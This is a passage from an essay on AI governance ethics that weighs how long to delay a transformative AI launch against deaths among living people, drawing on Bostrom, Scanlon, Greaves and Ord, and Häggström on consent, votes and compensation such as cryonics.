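A veto would be unworkable because about two people die every second, so somebody could object to any delay and somebody else could object to any launch. It makes more sense to treat the claim as a reason to give extra weight to living people's losses. If those losses count double, the credence needed to justify the 38-year wait rises from 62 to 76 percent. This approach still compares totals, so anyone who shares Scanlon's view of the technician will think it fails to address the objection.

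The claim could also be a reason for compensation, some of which could come as earlier medicine. Another form, which a reader suggested to Bostrom, is cryonics, or preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, though hardly anyone uses them. If everyone who died during the wait had a one-in-five chance of revival, living people would lose 16 points instead of 25 by moving from nine years to 38, and the threshold would fall to about 51 percent. Both the one-in-five chance and universal uptake are generous assumptions.

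### Who may decide for them

Rules for moral uncertainty tell a person how to act when she is unsure which moral view is right. Greaves and Ord suggest that groups whose members disagree could use the same method, but then somebody has to decide how much weight each view gets. Weighting views by how many people hold them would be fair in one way, but few people have compared these views. Weighting them by philosophers' credences would give a small profession great power.

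The decision makers also cannot infer people's wishes from their life expectancy. Some people object to radically longer lives on religious or other grounds. Dying before the launch may be no loss to them, and a planner who hurried on their behalf would be giving them something they reject.

A vote would take these differences into account, but a simple majority would tend to go against those who lose most by waiting. Only about a tenth of the world's population is over 65, so older people would lose any vote that split by age. The bargaining rules protect them better, since even a small bloc has something to trade. No vote could include people born during the wait, who may make up a large part of the population when the choice is made.

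If a launch needs majority consent, as Häggström argues, people could also demand a say before anyone imposes a long delay, since those who die during it haven't agreed to it either. There is good reason to ask for broader consent to a launch than to a delay, because a society can end a delay at any time but can't undo a failed launch, though this means little to someone who will die before the delay ends.

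There may be no such procedure in practice. Bostrom told a critic that the outcome will probably come from processes that are neither morally optimal nor as legitimate as they could be, so he asks how each party might want to influence the date. Suppose two developers could each lock in values, and both compare the nine-year and 38-year waits by share of attainable value. The leaders of one have 70 percent credence in the impersonal view and would wait 38 years, while the leaders of the other have 50 percent and would wait nine. Unless the first group can persuade or stop the second, the second will set the date for everyone.
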